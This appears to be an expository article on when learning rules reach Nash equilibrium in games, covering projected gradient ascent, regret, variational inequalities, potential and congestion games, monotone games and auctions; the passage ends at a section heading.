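# When learning reaches equilibrium in games: potential functions, variational stability and the case of auctions

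## Games, learning rules and the meaning of convergence

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do. Its central prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, but his proof doesn't show how players would reach it. The usual defence of the concept is an informal argument that people drop strategies that do badly and eventually reach an equilibrium. Researchers who study learning in games try to prove or refute this claim. It is true in some games, but in others the same sensible adjustments make players cycle through strategies forever.

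*Agentic Markets*, a survey by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), describes markets in which software uses online learning to set prices and bid for advertising space. The software is not given its competitors' costs or values, so it cannot compute an equilibrium beforehand and can reach one only by learning.

### Players, payoffs and the game gradient

Each player i in a game chooses an action, and a payoff function uᵢ assigns to every combination of actions a number that player i wants to be large. When the actions are finite in number, players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each action, and its payoff is the expected payoff. Write xᵢ for player i's strategy, x₋ᵢ for the strategies of everybody else, and x for the whole profile. A profile x* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative xᵢ,

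uᵢ(x*ᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ).

The equilibrium is strict if the inequality is strict for every xᵢ other than x*ᵢ.

In matching pennies, the standard small example, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the sides match and loses one unit if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser would always rather have shown the other side. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability one half.

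Most of the theory relies on calculus and therefore works with continuous games, where every strategy set is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (it contains the line segment between any two of its points), and the payoffs have continuous derivatives. Competition between firms over quantities can be a continuous game. Any finite game also becomes one when players randomize over their actions, since the probabilities over a finite list form a convex set and the expected payoff is a polynomial in them.

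The game gradient F collects each player's payoff derivative with respect to that player's own strategy:

F(x) = (∂u₁/∂x₁, ∂u₂/∂x₂, …, ∂uₙ/∂xₙ).

Each entry of F comes from a different payoff function, so F is not, in general, the gradient of any single function, and a step along F need not increase any common objective. This causes most of the difficulties in the subject. Players here maximise payoffs, so they move along F. Much of the literature has players minimise costs instead, as *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) does for matching pennies, and that reverses the inequalities below.

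### Learning rules, regret and two kinds of convergence

Projected gradient ascent is the simplest learning rule for a continuous game. In round t the players stand at x(t), and they move to

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + η F(x(t)) ),

where η > 0 is the step size and Π returns any point outside the strategy set to the nearest point inside it. All players step at once. Each needs only their own entry of F, that is, how their own payoff would change if they shifted a little. For very small η the path comes close to the solution of the differential equation dx/dt = F(x), at least away from the edges of the strategy set, and the differential equation is often easier to analyse.

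In dual averaging, a player keeps a running total of past gradients and chooses the strategy whose inner product with that total, minus a penalty on extreme strategies, is largest. With a quadratic penalty, the rule is closely related to projected gradient ascent, and with an entropy penalty it becomes the exponential weights rule, which multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows with its payoff.

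We can also judge a learning rule by the payoff it earns. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff the best single action in hindsight would have earned if the opponents had played the same way, minus the total the player actually earned. A rule is no-regret if regret divided by T goes to zero whatever the opponents do. This definition concerns only one player's payoff, but it constrains joint play when every player uses such a rule. Every player's average regret is small exactly when no player would have gained much per round by committing in advance to one fixed action against the observed frequencies of action combinations. A joint distribution against which no such commitment would bring any gain is a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the observed frequencies under no-regret learning approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

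The set of coarse correlated equilibria contains every Nash equilibrium, but it can be far larger. Bichler and colleagues note that a coarse correlated equilibrium may even assign positive probability to dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do.

Learning can converge in two senses. Last-iterate convergence means that the strategies played in each round approach an equilibrium, while time-average convergence means only that their running average does. For example, if a player alternates forever between two extreme strategies, the running average settles between them, but a bidder who meets that player in any round still faces one of the extremes.

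### The variational inequality

A Nash equilibrium leaves a mark on the game gradient. Take an equilibrium x* and let player i consider some other strategy xᵢ. Because the strategy set is convex, player i could move any fraction s of the way from x*ᵢ towards xᵢ. The payoff along this line is at its highest at s = 0, so its derivative there cannot be positive:

∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ (x*) · (xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ≤ 0.

Adding these inequalities over all players gives

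F(x*) · (x − x*) ≤ 0 for every profile x.

This is the variational inequality. At an equilibrium x*, the gradient F(x*) makes a right or obtuse angle with every direction in which the players are free to move. If x* lies in the interior of the strategy set, the players can move in any direction, so the condition reduces to F(x*) = 0. At an edge, F(x*) can be non-zero as long as it points straight out of the set.

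The converse needs an extra assumption. Suppose x* solves the variational inequality. Choosing an x that differs from x* in player i's strategy alone recovers the separate inequality for player i. If uᵢ is concave in player i's own strategy, its graph lies below its tangent, and so

uᵢ(xᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x*) + ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ (x*) · (xᵢ − x*ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x*).

No player can gain by deviating, so x* is a Nash equilibrium. Without concavity, a solution of the variational inequality need not be an equilibrium. For example, a lone player with payoff x² on the interval from −1 to 1 has zero derivative at x = 0, so x = 0 solves the variational inequality even though it gives the lowest payoff. Finite games with mixed strategies meet the concavity condition because each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, and linear functions are concave.

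The solutions of the variational inequality are also exactly the fixed points of projected gradient ascent. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) states the equivalence: for any step size η, a point z equals the projection of z + ηg exactly when g · (w − z) ≤ 0 for all allowed w. So in a game with concave payoffs, the fixed points of the learning rule are exactly the Nash equilibria. However, the rule may never get near one, as matching pennies shows.

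### Circling in matching pennies

Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 show heads. Then u₁ = 4(p − ½)(q − ½) and u₂ = −u₁. Measure both strategies from the equilibrium, with a = p − ½ and b = q − ½. The game gradient is F = (4b, −4a), and in continuous time the players follow

da/dt = 4b, db/dt = −4a.

The squared distance to the equilibrium, a² + b², changes at the rate 2a·4b − 2b·4a = 0, so play moves on a circle around the equilibrium, as long as the circle fits inside the square of allowed probabilities.

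Discrete steps make this worse by moving play away from the equilibrium. One simultaneous step of size η multiplies a² + b² by 1 + 16η², because a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. With η = 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 7.7 percent a round, and play that starts 0.1 away has left the largest circle inside the square after 22 rounds. The projection then keeps play in the square, but it never settles at the centre.

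The time averages still converge to equilibrium. Since b equals da/dt divided by 4, the average of b up to time T is (a(T) − a(0))/(4T), which goes to zero, and the same holds for a. Player 1's total regret in continuous time depends only on a(0) and a(T), so it stays bounded. Two no-regret learners can therefore have correct time averages even though their actual strategies never approach equilibrium.

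Part of this behaviour comes from the learning rule. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, study zero-sum games (one player's gain is the other's loss) with unbounded strategies. They show that if the players take turns instead of moving at the same time, the outward drift disappears and play cycles at a roughly constant distance from the equilibrium. They also list rules that do converge in zero-sum games, including the extragradient method, in which players take a trial step and use the gradient there for the real step. In the picture of the circle, the real step points inwards.

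### What no learning rule can do

Two theorems limit that hope, and they rest on quite different assumptions.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, study uncoupled learning rules, in which a player's movement depends only on everyone's current strategies and that player's own payoff function. The rules they consider are deterministic, continuously differentiable and run in continuous time, and every game in the family has a single Nash equilibrium. They also require the equilibrium to be linearly stable, meaning that all eigenvalues of the rule's derivative matrix there have negative real parts. They exhibit games for which no uncoupled rule meeting these conditions converges to equilibrium across any family that includes all nearby games. The theorem does not assume that players are rational, or even that they try to raise their payoffs.

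One version of the proof uses three players with two actions each, where each player wants to mismatch the next player round the table. The equilibrium is (½, ½, ½). If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium moves to (y, ½, ½) for some y near ½, because player 1's probability has to keep player 3 indifferent. A convergent rule must leave player 1 at rest at this new equilibrium. Player 1's payoff function is unchanged, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at (y, ½, ½) in the original game. This holds for every y near ½, so at the original equilibrium player 1's speed does not respond to small changes in player 1's own probability. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the derivative matrix there has zeros down its diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts.

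Some learning rules do converge when the assumptions are relaxed. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, allow random moves and a memory of the last two rounds. Under their simple rule, a player repeats an action if it is a best reply and no one changed action between those two rounds, and otherwise chooses at random. Play then reaches a pure equilibrium (one without randomising) with probability one in every game that has such an equilibrium. This is impossible in general with a memory of one round. The method is a random search with a stopping test rather than gradual improvement.

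Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction on knowledge and let players know every payoff function. The rule must be deterministic and continuous, in discrete or continuous time, and every Nash equilibrium must be a resting point. Their demanding notion of convergence requires a Lyapunov function, here a continuous function on the strategy space that falls along every path outside the equilibrium set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. They prove that no rule meets these conditions for a certain two-player game with three actions per player.

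The reason is the shape of the equilibrium set, which in this game is a closed loop. Soleymani and colleagues give a compact form of the argument. A convergent rule would eventually move the entire strategy space into a thin ring around the loop while leaving the loop itself in place. The strategy space has no holes, so the loop can be shrunk to a point within it. Applying the rule to every stage of this shrinking would shrink the loop to a point inside the ring, which is impossible.

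How much this rules out depends on the definition of convergence. Milionis and colleagues discuss a motion on a disc in which every point drifts upwards and stops at the rim. A point just above the bottom of the rim travels the whole height of the disc, so no Lyapunov function of the required kind exists, and under their definition the motion does not converge. The game with the loop is also degenerate, that is, it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. For any nondegenerate game, they construct a convergent rule that picks an equilibrium and moves straight towards it. They extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria and to a set of games of positive measure, but this extension assumes that every approximate equilibrium is a resting point. The theorem does not cover random rules.

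Moving directly to an equilibrium requires knowing where it is, and computing one is believed to be intractable in general. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, consider this the real obstacle. They conjecture that if some rule converged in every game, and each of its steps could be computed efficiently, then Nash equilibria could also be found efficiently (P = PPAD). They prove a weaker statement, for rules that come with an efficiently computable Lyapunov function, and leave the conjecture open. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) rules out time-average convergence to Nash equilibrium for a broad class of learning algorithms, so averaging is not a general solution either.

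Uncoupled rules can still converge in particular kinds of games. Hart and Mas-Colell list several, including two-player zero-sum games, and note that knowing a game belongs to one of these families gives a player information. In a two-player zero-sum game, for example, a player who knows their own payoffs also knows the opponent's. Researchers therefore look for conditions on the game, such as a potential function, monotonicity or variational stability, under which a given rule provably converges.

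These conditions are sufficient, which means they guarantee convergence wherever they hold. Players in a game that violates them may still converge for some other reason, just as six is even although it is not divisible by four. Auctions are an example of such a game.

### Auctions

In a sealed-bid auction for a single item, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bid wins. In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, and in a second-price auction the winner pays the highest losing bid. In an all-pay auction every bidder pays their own bid, which makes it a model for lobbying or patent races.

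With private values, each bidder knows their own value v for the item but only the probability distribution of the others' values. A strategy is then a bid function β that assigns a bid β(v) to each possible value v. A Nash equilibrium in such strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

The textbook example is a first-price auction with two bidders whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the opponent bids half their value, a bidder with value v who bids b ≤ ½ wins with probability 2b and has an expected payoff of (v − b)·2b, which is largest at b = v/2. A bid above ½ costs more without raising the chance of winning, since ½ already wins for certain. Bidding half one's value is therefore the best reply to an opponent who does the same, and β(v) = v/2 is an equilibrium. Bidding below one's value is called shading. It weakens with competition, and with n bidders the equilibrium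 bid is (n − 1)/n times the value.

In the second-price auction, it is an equilibrium for both bidders to bid honestly, meaning that each bids their value v. A bidder's own bid decides whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Bidding above v adds only wins at a price above v, and bidding below v gives up only wins that would have been profitable. This is true whatever the opponent bids, so an honest bidder doesn't need to predict the opponent's bid. There are other equilibria. For example, if one bidder always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither can gain by deviating. Honest bidding is the only symmetric equilibrium with an increasing bid function.

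A similar calculation for the all-pay auction gives a bid of v²/2. If the opponent bids this way, a bid b wins with probability √(2b), so the expected payoff v√(2b) − b is largest at b = v²/2. A bidder with value v pays v²/2 on average in all three formats.

Auctions don't fit the definition of a continuous game neatly, because a bidder's payoff jumps when their bid passes the opponent's, and it has no derivative at the jump. If the bidder is uncertain about the opponent's value and the opponent's bid function rises steadily, the expected payoff has no such jump, because a slightly higher bid beats only slightly more of the opponent's possible values. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses bid functions whose slope stays above some small positive number, and defines the game gradient on that space. The variational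 inequality keeps its form, with a bid function in place of a finite list of numbers. The other way to avoid the jump is to allow only finitely many values and bids and let the bidders use mixed strategies.

The formulas above depend largely on symmetry. When bidders' values come from different distributions, the first-price equilibrium conditions become a system of nonlinear differential equations that generally has no closed-form solution, and standard numerical solvers for such systems are unstable. Learning algorithms have become an alternative way to compute these equilibria. Bichler and colleagues observe that these algorithms find equilibria in a wide range of auctions for which no convergence theorem was available.

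## Potential games

In a potential game, a single function of all players' strategies increases whenever one player alone changes strategy and gains by it. Players can have different payoffs and even conflicting interests, but learning amounts to increasing this shared function. If players move one at a time or take small enough steps, they cannot cycle as they do in matching pennies. Robert Rosenthal found the first large family of such games in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in *Potential Games* (1996).

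### Definitions and tests

Let a₋ᵢ stand for the actions of everybody except player i. A function Φ is an exact potential if, for every player i, any two actions aᵢ and bᵢ, and every a₋ᵢ,

uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Monderer and Shapley also define three weaker versions. For a weighted potential, the payoff change equals the change in Φ times a fixed positive number wᵢ, which can differ between players. For an ordinal potential, only the signs of the two changes have to agree. A generalized ordinal potential must rise whenever the deviating player's payoff rises, but it may also change when that player is indifferent.

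A game can have an ordinal potential but no exact potential. Suppose player 1 gains 1 by switching from "top" to "bottom" when player 2 plays "left", and gains 2 when player 2 plays "right". Player 2's payoff is always zero. The function that equals 0 at top and 1 at bottom is an ordinal potential. No exact potential exists, because it would have to rise by 1 on the left and by 2 on the right without changing when player 2 moves.

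Monderer and Shapley's test for an exact potential in a finite game uses loops of four moves. In each loop, two players take turns switching to a second action and then back, while everyone else's action stays fixed. The game has an exact potential if and only if the movers' gains sum to zero around every such loop. These short loops are enough because we can construct Φ(a) by starting from a reference profile, changing one player's action at a time until the profile is a, and adding up the movers' gains. Swapping two consecutive moves replaces two sides of a four-move loop with the other two. If the gains sum to zero around every loop, the order of the moves doesn't affect the total, so Φ is well defined.

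Matching pennies fails this test. Starting from two heads, player 2 gains 2 by switching to tails, and player 1 then gains 2 by switching too. Each gains 2 again by switching back in the same order, which returns them to two heads with total gains of 8. Every move in this loop raises the mover's payoff, so the game doesn't even have a generalized ordinal potential.

In a smooth game, the corresponding test is that the cross-derivatives are equal:

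∂²uᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for all players i and j.

The test requires the matrix of derivatives of F, which Bichler and colleagues call the game Jacobian, to be symmetric. On a convex strategy set, F is the gradient of some function exactly when this matrix is symmetric. In matching pennies, the two off-diagonal entries are 4 and −4, so the game fails the test.

Competition over quantities can pass the test. Suppose two firms without costs produce x₁ and x₂ and sell at the price 1 − x₁ − x₂. Firm 1 earns x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂), so F = (1 − 2x₁ − x₂, 1 − x₁ − 2x₂). Both cross-derivatives are −1, and the potential is

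Φ = x₁ + x₂ − x₁² − x₁x₂ − x₂².

The potential peaks where each firm produces one third, which is the Nash equilibrium. The firms' joint profit is highest at a total output of one half, so the potential does not measure how well the players do together.

A game can lose its exact potential when a single payoff changes, because a loop may then no longer sum to zero. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) therefore measures how close a game is to having an exact potential, and finds that this measure predicts convergence, including in auctions.

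### Congestion games

In Rosenthal's games, players share resources such as roads. Each player picks a set of resources. The cost of each resource depends on how many players use it, and a player's total cost is the sum over the resources they picked.

Three drivers each choose one of two roads. The narrow road takes 2, 4 or 6 minutes when one, two or three cars use it, while the wide road always takes 5 minutes. For each road, Rosenthal's function adds up the travel times the road would have with one car, with two cars, and so on up to its actual number of cars. It then adds the totals for the two roads.

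| Cars on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Minutes on the wide road | Rosenthal's function | Total minutes driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 5 + 5 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | – | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |

If all three drivers are on the narrow road and one switches to another road, that driver's travel time falls from 6 to 5 minutes, and the function falls from 12 to 11. The two changes are always equal, because a driver who switches removes the last term of the old road's sum, which is their old travel time, and adds a new last term to the new road's sum, which is their new travel time. Since drivers want short travel times, the potential is minus Rosenthal's function.

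The potential is lowest with two cars on the narrow road, when no driver can save time by switching. The drivers' total travel time would be lower with only one car on that road, but a second driver could then save a minute by switching to it.

Monderer and Shapley proved that, conversely, every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. If vehicles differ in how much congestion they cause, as trucks and motorcycles do, a potential still exists when costs rise linearly with the load. With other cost functions, there may be no equilibrium in pure strategies.

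### Why improvements must end

An improvement path is a sequence of profiles in which one player at a time switches to an action that strictly raises their payoff. If a finite game has a generalized ordinal potential Φ, then Φ rises at every step of such a path, so no profile can occur twice. Since there are finitely many profiles, every improvement path must end, which Monderer and Shapley call the finite improvement property. A path can end only at a profile where no player can improve, and such a profile is a pure Nash equilibrium. This holds for better-response play, in which players take any improvement they find, and for best-response play, in which they take the largest.

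Conversely, if every improvement path in a finite game ends, the game has such a potential. Let Φ(a) be the number of profiles from which some improvement path leads to a. When a player's improving move changes the profile from a to b, every profile that leads to a also leads to b, and so does a itself. Hence Φ(b) is larger than Φ(a).

The argument fails when several players move at once. Two drivers on the same crowded road may both switch to the other road and crowd that one instead.

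### Gradient ascent by everyone at once

If a smooth game has an exact potential, the derivative of uᵢ in player i's own strategy equals the derivative of Φ in that strategy, so F = ∇Φ. When each player follows the gradient of only their own payoff, their joint movement is gradient ascent on Φ. The same is true of finite games with mixed strategies, where the expected value of Φ is a potential for the expected payoffs. (For each player, the two gradients may differ by an amount that is the same for every action, but the projection removes it because the probabilities must sum to one.) An ordinal potential need not carry over to mixed strategies, because it matches only the signs of payoff changes, and expected payoffs also depend on their sizes.

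In discrete time, the steps must be small compared with the curvature of Φ. Let L be a number such that ∇Φ changes by at most L times the distance moved, and let x′ be the profile that follows x under projected gradient ascent. Since x′ is the nearest allowed point to x + ηF(x),

(x + ηF(x) − x′) · (x − x′) ≤ 0, and so F(x) · (x′ − x) ≥ ‖x′ − x‖²/η.

This is the gain a flat slope would give. Curvature can take away at most (L/2)‖x′ − x‖², which leaves

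Φ(x′) − Φ(x) ≥ (1/η − L/2) ‖x′ − x‖².

With any step size below 2/L, the potential Φ rises in every round until the players reach a fixed point. Φ is bounded, so the squared step lengths have a finite sum and the steps shrink to zero. Every limit point of play is then a fixed point of the rule, and a fixed point is a Nash equilibrium if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy. The players come within ε of satisfying the equilibrium condition in O(1/ε²) rounds.

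*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends this argument to a class of games with a potential in which the players' actions also change the state of their environment. If every player takes gradient steps of size at most 1/β, where β replaces L, the most any player could gain by changing strategy alone goes to zero. The constant β depends on the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product, which is the number of joint actions.

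When Φ is concave, as in the example with two firms, the game is also monotone and every equilibrium maximises Φ. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) studies coordination games with an added regularisation term that makes payoffs strictly concave. Gradient ascent approaches the unique equilibrium exponentially fast if the payoffs are smooth, and more slowly otherwise. That equilibrium is an approximate equilibrium of the game without this term.

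### The starting point decides

Without concavity, a potential can have several peaks, and gradient ascent may end at a lower one. Suppose two players each choose standard A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Let p and q be their probabilities of choosing A. Their common payoff is the potential, and F = (3q − 1, 3p − 1). Under the continuous-time dynamics, p + q moves away from ⅔, so players who start above ⅔ end at A and players who start below it end at B, although both would prefer A. If the starting point is uniformly random, they end at B with probability 2/9.

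A third equilibrium, at p = q = ⅓, is a saddle point of the potential. Players reach it only if they start exactly on the line p + q = ⅔.

The three drivers also have a mixed equilibrium, in which each takes the narrow road with probability ¾. If they start with identical strategies, they receive identical gradients, so their strategies stay identical and, with small steps, approach this equilibrium. But any differences between their strategies grow. If they start with probabilities 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, the third ends up on the wide road and the other two on the narrow one. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos proved in 2009 that this instability is typical. For almost every choice of costs in a congestion game, the continuous-time exponential weights rule reaches a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point.

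### Steps that are too large

For the three drivers, L is 4, so the argument above guarantees progress for step sizes below ½. If they instead use a step size of 1 and all start at probability 0.8 of taking the narrow road, they all move to 0.6, then to 1, then to 0, and then alternate between 1 and 0 forever. This happens because all three react at once, even though each driver reacts correctly to the last round.

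*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that exponential weights can fail in the same way. In its example, two players choose between two identical roads, and the travel time on a road is half the number of players on it. Each player multiplies the probability of each road by e^(−10·expected travel time) and rescales. If both players start with the same probabilities, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which both alternate between probabilities of about 0.145 and 0.855 for the first road.

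When one road is 1.4 times as costly as the other and the step is larger still, they find a cycle of length three. A theorem of Li and Yorke then implies that the dynamics have cycles of every length and are chaotic, in the sense that there is an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again.

These are extreme step sizes. In the example with identical roads, where the highest possible cost is one unit, one extra unit of cost divides a road's weight by about 22,000. The choice of rule matters too. Palaiopanos and colleagues also study a linear variant, which multiplies each probability by 1 − ε·cost. The two variants almost coincide for small ε, but in every congestion game the linear one lowers Rosenthal's function in expectation in every round, for any constant ε that keeps the factors positive. It converges to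 a Nash equilibrium if the players start with positive probability on every action and the rule's fixed points are isolated.

### How long convergence takes

Improvement paths are finite, but their length can be exponential in the number of players. Suppose n players have two actions each. Some chains of profiles change one player's action at each step, while profiles further apart in the chain always differ in at least two players' actions. Such a chain can contain a constant fraction of all 2ⁿ profiles. If all players receive a common payoff of 1, 2, 3 and so on along the chain, and 0 elsewhere, then the only improving move from each profile in the chain is to the next one. An improvement path that starts at the beginning of the chain therefore follows it to the end.

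Learning rules with a long memory can be slow even with two players. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Monderer and Shapley proved that these frequencies converge to equilibrium in every finite potential game. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023) constructed games in which convergence takes a very long time. In their example with six actions, one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

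| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the cell worth 1, players who take turns giving best replies reach the cell worth 11, the only pure equilibrium, in ten moves. Under fictitious play they follow the same spiral, but they switch actions only once the new action's total payoff against past play catches up with the old one's. When play enters the cell worth k, the current action's total is k − 1 times the number of rounds spent in the previous two cells, while the better action's total is zero. The better action gains only 1 per round on the current one, so the wait at k is at least k − 1 times as long as the previous two waits together. These waits add up to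 more than 2.5 million rounds before the players first reach the cell worth 11. With n actions, the number of rounds grows at least as fast as 4ⁿ((n/2 − 2)!)⁴, however the players break ties.

Dual averaging, often called follow the regularized leader, also relies on running totals. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that dual averaging with a step size of at most 1/L never lowers the potential, even when all players move at once. The paper also uses a spiral like the one above to show that the method can need a number of rounds exponential in m log m to get near an equilibrium of a two-player game with m actions. This result holds for every penalty that treats all actions alike, so it covers exponential weights. Projected gradient ascent, which keeps no running totals, needs only polynomially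 many rounds for the same accuracy. For fictitious play with n players and two actions each, the new lower bound is doubly exponential, of order 2 to the power 2ⁿ in the simplest reading of the exponent.

A small change to regret matching can remove the problem. Regret matching plays each action that has positive accumulated regret with a probability proportional to that regret. An action that did badly for a long time has a large negative regret, and the player ignores it until its regret becomes positive. The variant regret matching⁺ resets negative regrets to zero in every round. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, prove that regret matching⁺ comes within ε of a Nash equilibrium of any potential game in a number of rounds of order 1/ε⁴, if players take turns and move only when they could gain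 more than ε. Each move then raises the potential by at least ε² divided by the size of the player's regrets. Those regrets grow no faster than √t, so after T rounds the potential has risen by an amount of order ε²√T. Because the potential is bounded, T can be at most of order 1/ε⁴. If players also gradually discount old regrets, the bound improves to order 1/ε².

The original rule can take exponentially long in the same class of games, even though its average play comes within ε of the set of coarse correlated equilibria after about 1/ε² rounds. Low regret therefore does not show that players are close to a Nash equilibrium, even in a potential game.

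Running totals can even prevent convergence. *Follow the Regularized Leader Does Not Converge in Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, October 2026) constructs an infinitely differentiable potential on which continuous-time dual averaging with a quadratic penalty never approaches an equilibrium condition, although the potential never falls. Two coordinates of the strategy profile move ever more slowly along a curve that keeps oscillating, while several others stay at zero. At any time after a short initial phase, the potential has a clearly positive derivative in at least one of the coordinates at zero, so raising that coordinate would increase the potential. But earlier negative derivatives outweigh the positive ones in its running total, so the rule leaves it at zero. Projected gradient ascent would respond to the current derivative immediately.

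This failure requires a potential that is smooth but not analytic, meaning that near some point no power series represents it. The potential of a finite game is a polynomial in the players' probabilities, so it is analytic. For such games, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that continuous-time dual averaging with a quadratic penalty always converges to a single Nash equilibrium.

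## Monotone games

The slope of a single player's concave payoff falls as the player moves further in any direction, so moving uphill leads to a maximum. In a monotone game, the slopes of all the players' payoffs, taken together, fall in the same way. The players don't need a common objective, so the condition covers games of pure conflict that have no potential function.

With one player and a one-dimensional strategy, concavity means that (u′(x) − u′(y))(x − y) ≤ 0, so the slope is never higher at the larger strategy. A game is monotone if its game gradient has the corresponding property:

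(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0 for all profiles x and y.

If only player i's strategy differs between x and y, the inequality constrains only the slope of player i's payoff in their own strategy. Every payoff in a monotone game is therefore concave in the player's own strategy, as *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016) observes. But a game with such payoffs need not be monotone. In the earlier game with standards A and B, each payoff is linear in the player's own probability, but a move towards A by one player makes A more attractive to the other. Both entries of F rise by 3 between p = q = 0 and p = q = 1, so the game is not monotone.

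### Rosen's condition and its relatives

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, introduced a strict version of the condition with a positive weight rᵢ for each player:

Σᵢ rᵢ (Fᵢ(x) − Fᵢ(y)) · (xᵢ − yᵢ) < 0 whenever x and y differ.

Rosen called this condition diagonal strict concavity. The weights are useful because multiplying one player's payoff by a positive constant rescales that player's entry of F without changing anyone's incentives. If all weights equal 1, the condition is strict monotonicity.

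The family also includes stronger and weaker conditions. In the table, x and y are any two different profiles, and each condition implies the one below it.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −μ‖x − y‖² for some fixed μ > 0 |
| Strictly monotone | (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) < 0 |
| Monotone | (F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0 |
| Pseudo-monotone | If F(y) · (x − y) ≤ 0, then F(x) · (x − y) ≤ 0 |
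| Quasi-monotone | If F(y) · (x − y) < 0, then F(x) · (x − y) ≤ 0 |

Games with one player show the difference between the last three. The bell-shaped payoff e^(−x²) is pseudo-monotone because its slope always points towards the peak at 0, but it is not monotone because it is not concave far from the peak, where it flattens out. The payoff x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 is only quasi-monotone. Its slope is zero at x = 0, so 0 solves the variational inequality, although the player does best at x = 1. Pseudo-monotonicity rules out solutions like this, which do not maximise the player's payoff.

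### At most one equilibrium

Suppose a strictly monotone game had two different equilibria, x* and y*. Each satisfies the variational inequality, so

F(x*) · (y* − x*) ≤ 0 and F(y*) · (x* − y*) ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives (F(x*) − F(y*)) · (x* − y*) ≥ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. The same proof works under Rosen's condition if we first multiply each player's part of the variational inequality by rᵢ. Rosen also proved that a game with concave payoffs on compact convex strategy sets has at least one equilibrium, so under his condition there is exactly one.

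### The Jacobian test

Let J be the game Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F. The change in F from y to x is the average of J along the straight line between them, multiplied by x − y. The game is therefore monotone if vᵀJ(x)v ≤ 0 at every profile x and for every direction v, and strictly monotone if the inequality is strict for every non-zero v. Since vᵀJv depends only on the symmetric part of J, (J + Jᵀ)/2, we can check monotonicity by checking that this matrix has no positive eigenvalues at any profile, and strict monotonicity by checking that all its eigenvalues are negative. For Rosen's condition, we first multiply player i's rows of J by rᵢ, then apply the same test.

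A potential game must have a symmetric J, but a monotone game can have any antisymmetric part. In matching pennies, J has rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0). Its symmetric part is zero, so the game is monotone but not strictly monotone.

### Two firms

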